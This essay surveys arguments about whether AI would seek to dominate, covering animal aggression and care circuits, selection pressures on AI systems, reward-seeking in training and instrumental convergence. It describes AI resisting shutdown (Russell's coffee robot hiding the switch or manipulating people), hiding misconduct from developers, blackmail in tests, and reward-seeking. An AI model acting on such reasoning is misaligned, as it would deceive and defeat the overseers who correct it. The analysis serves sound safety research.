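The brain's reward system seems to serve both aggression and caregiving. One of its main parts is the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine. *Nucleus Accumbens Drd1-Expressing Neurons Control Aggression Self-Administration and Aggression Seeking in Mice* (2019) reports that cells there with one type of dopamine receptor have a critical influence on how rewarding mice find aggression and how much they seek it. According to Jamieson and Kohl, damaging part of the nucleus accumbens, or blocking its dopamine receptors with drugs, makes mother rats worse at fetching and grooming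 their pups.

Dopamine also seems to help animals learn to care for young. In female mice that had never given birth, dopamine cells were most active when the mice touched a pup, and this activity declined as the mice got better at bringing pups back to the nest. The decline fits the pattern Schultz described, in which the response to a reward fades as the animal learns to expect it. When researchers briefly silenced the cells during contact, the mice were worse at fetching pups later.

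The lateral habenula, a small brain region that can inhibit dopamine cells, is also involved in both aggression and caregiving. *The lateral habenula as a master regulator* distinguishes reactive, unpleasant aggression, which is associated with more activity in this region, from rewarding aggression, which is associated with less. When researchers stimulated a pathway that inhibits the region, mice came to prefer the place where they had fought, and blocking the pathway had the opposite effect. First-time mouse mothers with damage to the lateral habenula have trouble fetching pups and building nests.

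Care and attack separate more clearly around the hypothalamus. Damage to the medial preoptic area stops a female rat from fetching pups, grooming them and building nests, though she can still move and perceive much as before. A neighbouring region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, contains cells that make mice of both sexes attack infants. Jamieson and Kohl describe the two groups of cells as a switch, because activity in either one suppresses the other. An animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between them. *Aggression Unleashed* reports that the region that drives fights between males also helps regulate an animal's motivation to seek out aggression.

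A small biological change can make an animal care for young it would otherwise attack. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. If researchers remove or disable an organ that detects chemical signals on contact, the males stop attacking pups and look after them, without having become more intelligent or been rewarded for kindness. In another experiment, weakly stimulating one group of cells made males groom pups, while stimulating the same cells more strongly could make the males kill them.

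Most of this evidence comes from rodents, and nobody has tested these switches in people. Brain imaging does suggest that the human reward system also responds to signals from infants.

### Byrnes on human social rewards

Steven Byrnes tries to explain human social behaviour in similar terms. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and starts out knowing very little. The steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds our innate drives and works roughly like a reward function. Jamieson and Kohl's review gives this idea some support, but it also stresses how much experience reshapes the parental circuits, so the line between fixed drives and learning is probably less sharp than Byrnes draws it.

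In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward. The kind a person feels depends on whether their brain is treating someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I like to see them happy | Approval: I like them to think well of me |
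| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I like to see them suffer | Provocation: I like to pick a fight with them |

Suppose a woman hears that her neighbour has broken his ankle. If they are friends, she winces and takes him soup. If he cut down her hedge last week, the news may cheer her up. The event and her intelligence are the same in both cases, but her brain produces a different reward.

In a reply to a reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests how a friend could become an enemy. In his example, two sisters have to share one takeaway, but one wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Each sister's preference makes the other's evening worse, so each comes to see the other a little less as a friend and more as an enemy. Byrnes says he hasn't worked out the mechanism in detail. As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would represent friend and enemy, so the theory is still speculative.

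Byrnes thinks approval is the reward that matters most in daily life. It makes people want to help, but it also makes them claim credit, avoid blame and seek status. A person can get a little of this reward just by imagining a friend's admiration, and Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. This would explain why many people behave decently when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he contrasts these people with a robot that gets a reward whenever its trainer notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them.

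Byrnes thinks that approval reward is the main social instinct that keeps most people from being ruthless, and that a reward-trained AI would lack it unless its programmers built it in. Hinton's related proposal is to give AI something like a mother's instincts.

### Dominance and prestige

People can gain rank without threatening anybody. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes distinguishes dominance from prestige. In dominance, typically both people want to lead, and one gives way because she is afraid of offending the other. Prestige typically involves one person wanting to follow another because she likes or admires them. On a building site, the apprentices may obey a foreman because he can sack them, and copy an old joiner because they wish they could work like him.

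Zeng et al., in *Dominance in humans*, give a similar account, in which people yield to somebody who could hurt them or withhold something they need, but resist when they can. They note that some researchers think coercion plays little or no role in how people gain status, unlike in other great apes. The factory owner in a remote town shows that fear can still make people obey, but she might have inherited her position or earned it through skill, so her example doesn't tell us how people usually gain status.

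If intelligent people turned out to lead more often than others, one reason could be that they give good advice and others choose to follow it. The old joiner, for example, has influence because of his skill, and he may not want it. A link between intelligence and leadership would therefore be poor evidence that intelligence produces a wish to dominate.

People can want to lead without wanting to dominate. Byrnes points out that whoever leads gets more of the other things they want, such as their choice of restaurant or topic of conversation. An expert guide in a dangerous country wants to decide where the tourists go because she knows the area and they don't, and they are glad to let her.

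Byrnes compares this to how people behave near cliffs. We keep back from the edge partly because we know a fall would hurt, and partly because evolution gave us a fear of heights. He suspects the wish to lead also comes partly from practical reasoning and partly from two innate drives, to feel admired and to feel feared, which are much stronger in some people than in others. He doubts there is a separate innate drive to lead. The drive to feel feared comes closest to what the inference predicts for machines, and Byrnes thinks people have it because it is part of their innate reward system, not because they are intelligent.

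People can easily overestimate how much of human dominance comes from a drive to dominate. A chief executive may crush a competitor because she promised her shareholders a good year. A man who finds ants in his kitchen will probably poison them, and he is more likely to be annoyed by the chore than to enjoy his power over them. Animals that fight for rank often get mates or food by it. This supports Pinker, Zador and LeCun when they deny that intelligence brings a drive to dominate, since the drive may be less common than the behaviour. It also makes their reassurance about AI less convincing, because an AI, like the man with the ants, could do harm without that drive.

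### How people treat those in their power

People have hunted species to extinction, bred others for meat, and conquered and enslaved weaker peoples. They also spend years raising infants, nurse the sick, and grieve for their dogs. Often the same people do both. A slave owner could nurse his own sick daughter and sell another man's daughter the next day. He was equally intelligent both times, so something else must explain why he treated them differently.

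Four familiar relationships differ in several ways at once:

| Relationship | Feeling for the other's welfare | Kin? | Dependent? | Rivals for resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and baby | Usually strong | Usually | Yes | A little, for time and sleep |
| Owner and pet dog | Often strong | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Farmer and pig | Usually weaker | No | Yes | No, the pig is the resource |
| Settlers and the people whose land they want | Often weak or hostile | No | Not at first | Yes |

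Kinship helps explain why care evolved. According to Jamieson and Kohl, selection favours parental care when looking after the present young increases an animal's lifetime reproduction more than other uses of its time and energy would. But the feeling of care, once it exists, isn't limited to relatives. In 30% to 50% of mammal species, animals other than the parents help look after young. Byrnes notes that people can even feel sorry for a teddy bear.

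Dependence gives one party power over the other but doesn't determine how that party will use it. A pig relies on the farmer as completely as a dog relies on its owner, but the farmer raises the pig for slaughter. A mouse pup is as helpless with its mother, who feeds it, as with a strange male, who may kill it.

Rivalry gives people more to gain from domination. The settlers gain land by driving people off it, and if Byrnes is right about the sisters and their takeaway, the conflict may also make it easier to see those people as enemies. But the farmer can send his pig to slaughter without rivalry or hatred, because he doesn't care enough about the pig to give up the money.

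The reward that people get from another's welfare is the most promising explanation, since it can explain why they treat the dog and the pig differently when kinship, dependence and rivalry don't. But sympathy is unreliable. Byrnes notes that we may not think about the person at all, or not see them as a person, or see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe they are doing fine. Sympathy can itself give us a reason to do these things, because another's pain is unpleasant to witness and we can relieve that feeling by looking away as well as by helping. The slave owner, for example, had strong reasons to tell himself that the girl he sold wouldn't suffer as his own daughter would.

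Strong sympathy doesn't guarantee respect for what the other wants, either. Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would push us to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and that we mostly refrain because of approval reward. Approval reward doesn't usually protect pets in this way. People who adore their dogs still decide what the dogs eat, whether they breed and often when they die.

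## Selection among AI systems as a source of selfish behaviour

Natural selection doesn't require genes or bodies. If people copy some AI systems and drop others, the copied systems and their traits become common. This kind of selection weakens Zador and LeCun's argument that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they did not evolve.

### Does natural selection apply to AI?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must tend to resemble those they came from, and some variants must spread more than others. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will probably meet all three.

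They clearly vary. Several companies build models, and customers adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules.

AI models can also inherit traits from earlier models. A developer can copy a model exactly, adjust an old version, or train a new model on an old one's answers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) at Google DeepMind traced two of Gemini's unwanted behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model whose answers it had learned from. For some small sets of prompts, removing the teacher's answers from the training data didn't get rid of the behaviours, but replacing them with a different teacher's answers did. So a model can inherit a trait that nobody chose and that is hard to filter out.

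As for differences in success, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one, and that a platform cuts off an agent that breaks its rules. This selection can be very fast. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview, the company Cursor tests a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours, releasing it if it has improved and discarding it if it hasn't.

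So AI systems do undergo selection in Lewontin's sense. His conditions don't determine which traits will spread, though, and the disagreement is about that.

### Hendrycks's case that selfishness wins

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or an AI to spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require a selfish motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which lets the mother mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon lose out to the genes of lions that kill rivals' cubs.

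He expects competition to do something similar to AI. Companies and armies will hand more decisions to AI agents because agents are cheaper and faster than people, and those that refuse will fall behind. After months without a mistake, users will drop their checks to save money. Some will also loosen the rules, for instance by replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will tend to do better, and rivals will copy it. Eventually AIs will design their own successors, and thousands of generations could pass before people noticed the change.

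Animals sometimes evolve to help others, mainly when the others are relatives or are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect us from AIs that are better than people at everything, because they wouldn't be our relatives and we would have little to offer them. He also thinks a few careful developers couldn't solve the problem by building altruistic AIs, because less altruistic AIs would outcompete theirs.

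Whether selection favours AI systems that cheat depends on the consequences of cheating. Suppose two companies rent out AI bookkeepers. One bookkeeper never breaks tax law, and the other breaks it whenever it expects to get away with it, which saves each client £50 a month. If clients choose only by savings, the second bookkeeper will spread. But if inspectors catch it one month in ten and fine the client £1,000 each time, cheating costs the client an average of £100 a month, more than the £50 it saves, so the honest bookkeeper will spread instead.

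Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also covers much more than domination. An AI that takes over a task and puts someone out of work is often selfish in his sense, regardless of what it wants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. An AI that helps in this way might be doing exactly what its users asked. These behaviours could still lead people to lose control over their future, but an AI could do these things without wanting power.

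### Wolves, dogs and chatbots

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this is a reason to expect selfishness. They point out that dogs meet the conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But people decide which dogs breed, and an owner usually puts down a dog that attacks people, or at least doesn't breed from it. As a result, most breeds are much tamer than wolves.

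Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with Lewontin's broad definition of selection, which includes dog breeding, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

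They add that engineers borrow ideas from competitors and redesign whole AI systems at once, while wild animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents. These differences make it harder for a trait to build up over many generations without anyone intending it.

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) gives examples of tameness in chatbots. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its developer rushes to retrain it. Some chatbots have become so cautious that users complain they are boring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller case. The company trained its model on customer service tasks that sometimes required it to ask questions, and the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers penalised the habit, and it became less common.

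Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill. Breeders may also fail to remove an old trait. Boudry notes that cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. AI has no wild ancestors, which should make it easier to tame, but language models learn from human writing, some of which describes how to get and keep power.

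### What the breeder can see

Both versions of *The Selfish Machine* quote Darwin's contrast between human breeders and nature: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to breed tame AI, because an advanced AI, unlike a dog, might work out what its breeder wants and pretend to be gentle until it has been selected. If developers penalise only the misconduct they can see, they may end up with models that hide it. In the Gemini safety report discussed earlier, Google said it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, and the model then mentioned a smaller share of its shortcuts.

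Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness in this way, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also think that for natural selection to be responsible, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers stopping it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection must create selfishness. But AIs could still end up selfish, because a bad reward function could produce the first selfish motive, and selecting AIs by how they appear to behave could then fail to remove it.

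Boudry also argues that competition needn't make products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe, which he attributes mainly to strict regulation driven by public fear.

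But passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. The bookkeeper's clients, by contrast, benefit from its cheating, while other taxpayers bear the cost. Hendrycks makes a similar point about successful companies that pollute. The nuclear example supports regulation at least as much as it supports competition. Customers can push companies to fix the problems that affect customers, but someone else may have to protect other people.

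The two pictures are therefore ends of a scale:

| What decides which AI systems get copied | What tends to spread |
|---|---|
| Developers who test conduct carefully | Conduct they like, as far as they can see it |
| Customers who compare price and results | Whatever customers notice and want, even if it harms others |
| An automatic scorer that checks only whether the task got done | Getting the task done by any means the scorer accepts |
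| The systems' own ability to copy themselves and avoid deletion | Seizing computers and resisting removal |

Dog breeding resembles the top row, and Hendrycks's lions resemble the bottom row. The scorer in the third row is common in training. *Alignment by Socialization* describes test environments that people design but in which they do not judge the results, and the scorer rewards finishing the task in every situation. People still control which systems get copied, so the systems count as domesticated, but nobody selects them for gentleness.

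AI would move down the table if companies replaced human judgement with automatic scores, or if AIs began to choose their own successors. It would reach the bottom if programs copied themselves from computer to computer without permission and the copies varied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. People could also set up such a contest on purpose. Boudry recounts Pedro Domingos's idea of a walled park where robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce.

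Selection among AIs wouldn't necessarily become blind if humans lost control of it. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AIs might plan their own development, much as breeders plan that of animals. But this would help people only if the AIs' plans took people into account, and competing AIs might face the same pressure to cut corners that companies face now.

### Reward training as selection among behaviours

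Selection also happens inside a single model. During reinforcement learning, the model's responses vary, the updated model resembles the old one, and better-rewarded behaviours become more common while others become rarer.

Reflection AI wanted its model, Beam, to admit when it didn't know an answer. A right answer earned 1, an admission of ignorance 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Suppose a model faces hard questions on which its guesses are right 20% of the time. Guessing then earns 0.2 on average and admitting ignorance earns 0.5. A simple rule from evolutionary theory, the replicator equation, makes each behaviour grow at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average reward:

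new share = old share × (1 + own reward − average reward)

If the model admits ignorance 10% of the time at first, the average reward is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. In the first round, the rate of admitting ignorance therefore grows by 0.5 − 0.23, or 27%, and the rate of guessing falls by 3%.

| Rounds completed | Share admitting | Next change in admitting | Share guessing | Next change in guessing |
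|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +27% | 90% | −3% |
| 5 | 30% | +21% | 70% | −9% |
| 10 | 66% | +10% | 34% | −20% |
| 20 | 98% | +0.5% | 2% | −29% |

If the developers instead reward only correct answers, an admission earns 0, and the same rule reduces the share of admissions from 10% to about 0.1% in 20 rounds. Selection spreads whichever behaviour scores higher, so the scoring determines whether honesty or bluffing spreads.

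Real training changes the shares at different speeds, but it has the same basic requirements. A behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would score. Beam rarely admitted ignorance at first, so the developers showed it examples before rewarding it for doing so. They also discarded questions on which every sampled response earned the same reward, since selection requires differences in reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives, and argues that what a model tries in training determines which motives the reward function evaluates.

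### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, presents a framework for measuring this kind of selection in real models. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning methods. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

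Suppose a developer has time for 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the training tasks. A model needs 50 attempts at a task to learn a method specific to that task, and 800 attempts across all tasks to learn the general strategy of working out what a grader will reward. With 10 tasks, it learns every specific method within 500 attempts, before the general strategy is useful. With 100 tasks, it gets only 10 attempts at each, which is too few to learn any specific method, but it still has enough practice overall to learn the general strategy.

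An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explores a similar idea with a mathematical model. On each task, the model's expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b

where p is the chance that it reasons about reward, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it doesn't. If a is larger than b, training raises p. But b can catch up, since the model also gets better at the task itself, and it improves faster at whichever approach it uses more. A rare habit of thinking about reward may therefore lose on a single task even if it helps at first.

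Adding tasks changes the outcome if the habit of thinking about reward carries over from one task to another and the skills specific to each task don't. In the essay's simulations, the rarer the habit was at the start, the more tasks it needed to win. The essay calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about reward. A reader raised the further problem that if a reward-seeker still has to learn each task's skills, thinking about reward may only add work.

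Training has become varied. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of training environments at about a million. But companies have also greatly increased computing power, so each task may get as much practice as before, while the prediction assumes that computing power stays the same. The evidence from real models is mixed. Later snapshots of o3 sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat that experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect.

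Seeking reward works across many tasks, but so does trying to do what the user wants. If the grader never made a mistake, a sincere helper and an equally able reward-seeker would earn the same reward, and the replicator equation would leave their shares unchanged. The reward-seeker gains an advantage when the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and treats it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

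A drive to dominate would spread among AI systems if it led to better-rewarded behaviour than the alternatives, or if it accompanied another trait that did. Developers can also select for kinder traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests of good conduct, including in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted when testers pressured them to misbehave. The tests measured conduct, so these results don't establish what the models want, but they do show that reward can make good conduct spread too.

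## Control over others as a means to other goals

An agent can have a reason to control people even if neither training nor selection has made it want power for its own sake. Having a goal that people could interfere with may be enough.

### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he says, the robot will copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist attempts to turn it off. He compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

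A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play while it is off, so staying on helps it achieve its goal, as Omohundro explains in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). More energy and computing power help too. The robot would also protect its goal from change, for the same reason Häggström's paperclip-maximising agent would.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. *Rational agents have universal drives*, a 2013 post on his website, says that a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". A designer could therefore add something that does. These aren't drives to dominate, since the chess robot seeks control only for the sake of chess.

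Bostrom stated the idea more generally in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His five examples are survival, keeping current final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

All five of these goals have exceptions. A program with a perfect copy elsewhere may not mind losing one machine. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it in a deal. Intelligence is not always worth the resources it takes. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its brain. And an agent that arrives after equally powerful rivals have taken all the resources may gain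 nothing by trying to expand.

Bostrom's main worry is that good behaviour could also be a means to another goal. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because they keep its computers running. If it later found that it could calculate more digits by destroying the people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

The argument works best for agents that pursue their goals consistently. Omohundro expects powerful systems to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. A system that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. But Bostrom points out that an agent has little reason to remove an inconsistency that it doesn't expect anyone to exploit, so a powerful system might keep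 fairly inconsistent goals.

Zador, LeCun and Pinker argued that people seek power because of how we evolved, and that machines needn't share our motives. Joseph Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the case for expecting machines to seek power rests on power being as useful to them as to us, so it doesn't depend on machines resembling people. He gives some weight to a different version of the objection, which is that humans evolved without anyone trying to stop them from seeking power, whereas engineers would be trying to stop their machines and might not find this very hard.

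### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange that began when LeCun shared his and Zador's article on Facebook. Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it reaches the coffee, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell said the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk from the person. The robot would have no hatred, survival instinct or wish for power, he said, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

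We can check this with a little algebra. Suppose the coffee is k steps away and delivering it earns a reward of 1. If the robot goes straight there, the person switches it off first with probability p, so this plan is worth

(1 − p)γᵏ

The robot could instead spend one extra step making sure that nobody can switch it off. It would then certainly deliver the coffee, but one step later, so this plan is worth

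γᵏ⁺¹

Dividing both by γᵏ shows that the robot should remove the risk only if γ is greater than 1 − p. If the risk is 1%, γ has to be above 0.99. For a coffee ten steps away, the two plans compare like this:

| Discount factor γ | Go straight | Remove the risk first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.989 | Remove the risk |
| 0.98 | 0.809 | 0.801 | Go straight |

So Russell's "however small" claim is true only if interfering has no downside for the robot. It may have none in his example, but in this version it takes a step, and an impatient robot won't take an extra step to remove a 1% risk.

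Impatience is an unreliable safeguard, though, because a longer job gives the person more chances to switch the robot off. Suppose the chance is 0.1% at each step. The total risk is about 1% over ten steps, but over 21 steps it passes 2%, and even the robot with γ at 0.98 should then interfere. A robot this impatient would also be of little use for long jobs, since a reward 300 steps away would count for only about 0.002 of its full value.

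A designer could also subtract a penalty c from the robot's reward for interfering. If γ is 1, so that delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, going straight is worth 1 − p and interfering is worth 1 − c. The robot then interferes only if p is greater than c. With a risk of 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop the robot from interfering.

### Does the motive end with the task?

LeCun first replied that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee, so you can turn it off then. He is right in this example, because the robot has no more reward to lose.

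Many useful jobs have no clear end. A robot that brings coffee to an office every morning always has to do it again the next day. Even a limited goal might not give an agent a reason to stop. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again in case of a mistake, and then use more resources to check the count. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. If it had to pay a small charge for electricity, the charge would eventually outweigh the value of another check and the agent would stop.

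LeCun's point is therefore a good reason to give machines short tasks with clear endings, but it doesn't help while a task is under way, when somebody is most likely to notice that the machine is doing something wrong.

### Can designers add enough safeguards?

LeCun also said that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. He compared this to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another researcher in the discussion, asked why anybody would build a coffee robot that could kill people and not teach it that coffee isn't worth a life.

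The penalty c works as a safeguard if it is large enough, and how large it must be depends on the job. If success is worth 100 instead of 1, the robot interferes whenever 100p is greater than c. With a 1% chance of being switched off, the penalty would have to be at least 1, so the old penalty of 0.02 would be too small to prevent interference. If people became more worried about the robot and the chance rose to 50%, the penalty would have to be at least 50.

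The penalty also has to cover every way of interfering. Suppose the designer penalises the robot for harming the person or touching the switch. The robot could still hide the switch behind a cupboard, send the person on a pointless errand, or persuade her that switching it off would be dangerous. None of these carries a penalty, so c is 0 for each, and a perfectly patient robot would use one to remove even a tiny risk of being switched off. Omohundro expected workarounds like these, and suggested in his talk that a system forbidden to alter its own code might build another system to do the forbidden work.

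If the designer penalised any action that makes a shutdown less likely, the robot would also be penalised for doing its job well, since people rarely switch off a robot that brings good coffee on time. The designer would have to distinguish between earning people's trust and manipulating them, which is much harder than specifying that the robot mustn't touch a switch. Richard Mallah added in the debate that there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

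LeCun accepted that designers can't foresee everything. He wanted objectives that people could change quickly when problems appeared, and gave the example of Facebook, which stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that connected billions of people.

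Both described the same events accurately. Facebook's designers chose a bad objective and later changed it, which they could do because their software couldn't stop them. A more capable robot might have both the ability to prevent such a change and a reason to. Giving the coffee robot a different job would keep the coffee from arriving, just as switching it off would. So p can stand for the chance that somebody changes the objective, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Changing objectives is a good safeguard against mistakes as long as the system can't prevent the change or has no reason to.

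In 2019, LeCun could also say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That point is much less reassuring now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face did.

### Are means weaker than built-in drives?

LeCun argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he said, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others.

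The coffee robot example partly supports his view. With a 1% risk of shutdown and no discounting, removing the risk is worth 0.01 to the robot and the coffee is worth 1, so the reason to interfere is a hundred times weaker than the reason to fetch coffee. If the risk were 90%, removing it would be worth almost as much as the coffee. But even a weak reason is enough if it is stronger than the reasons against interfering. Most people don't feel strongly about locking the front door, but they do it every day because it takes a second.

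The orangutans don't settle the matter either, since they live mostly alone and have few others to control.

Whether an agent seeks control for its own sake or as a means to another goal affects whether we should expect it to dominate others. Someone who loves power will look for people to control, but a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has no use for control when nobody interferes with its task. Its behaviour should depend heavily on its circumstances, which designers may be able to change.

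### Would retaliation or guard machines deter it?

Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan, because other people might retaliate or build robots to stop machines from killing. LeCun similarly proposed machines designed only to neutralise dangerous AI. He expected these always to beat a general-purpose machine with similar computing power, because he thought specialised machines outperform general ones.

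Suppose that if the robot interferes, somebody stops it before it delivers the coffee with probability g. With γ at 1 and no penalty, interfering is worth 1 − g, so the robot should do it only if g is less than p, the risk of a shutdown. If that risk is 1%, a 2% chance of being stopped is enough to deter it. This is a strong point in Zador's favour, because attacking people is usually far more dangerous than tolerating a small risk from them.

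But deterrence gets weaker as people become more determined to stop the robot. If they will certainly switch it off, going straight for the coffee is worth nothing. The robot then has nothing to lose by resisting, so even a 99% chance of retaliation wouldn't deter it.

Retaliation also deters violence better than it deters quiet methods that people may not notice. Zador said that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador's argument makes a massacre look less likely, but people could still lose control of a machine without one.

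Russell found the idea of guard machines terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise the debate fairly, took him to mean that the guards would be armed and could also have bad objectives. LeCun answered that they would be like police with authority only over AI systems. This is what their designers would want them to be, so he was assuming that designers can give at least the guards the right objective.

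Bengio thought the two sides differed partly over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, but Russell wouldn't be with humanity's survival at stake. LeCun thought people would have to design an existential threat on purpose. Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample. Nobody created them to endanger humanity, he said, but they pursued profit and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to limit the damage.

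### A robot that understands the request

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a short essay written in response to the debate, tries to improve LeCun's case by distinguishing between two robots that are easy to confuse. One is like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, built only to carry coffee. It might scald someone, but it couldn't plan to take over a building. The other can carry out almost any spoken request, including requests it wasn't trained for.

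The second robot has to infer a lot from the words "fetch the coffee", including whose coffee to fetch, how much to bring, and whether to add sugar. It also has to realise that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills, or download a picture of a cup instead. The essay suggests that a robot that could get all of this right would be unlikely to consider the errand a success if somebody died along the way. Some safeguards might therefore come with the ability to understand people.

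This is a good reason to doubt that a very capable assistant would kill someone to get a cup of coffee because it took the request too literally. But as Loosemore's critics pointed out, a robot can understand what people want without caring about it. A reader of the essay also objected that such a robot's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, so it might fetch coffee well while also working to create a new race of beings that constantly made very easy requests.

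### Do most goals favour staying on?

Russell's robot has one particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether most goals would give an agent similar reasons. Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that trained agents need not want reward.

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can choose one of three rooms and stay there. Each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a perfectly patient robot that picks the best outcome will avoid shutdown 75% of the time, though nobody has rewarded it for surviving.

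Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in situation s, they calculate

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. The position with three rooms to choose from has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three rewards.

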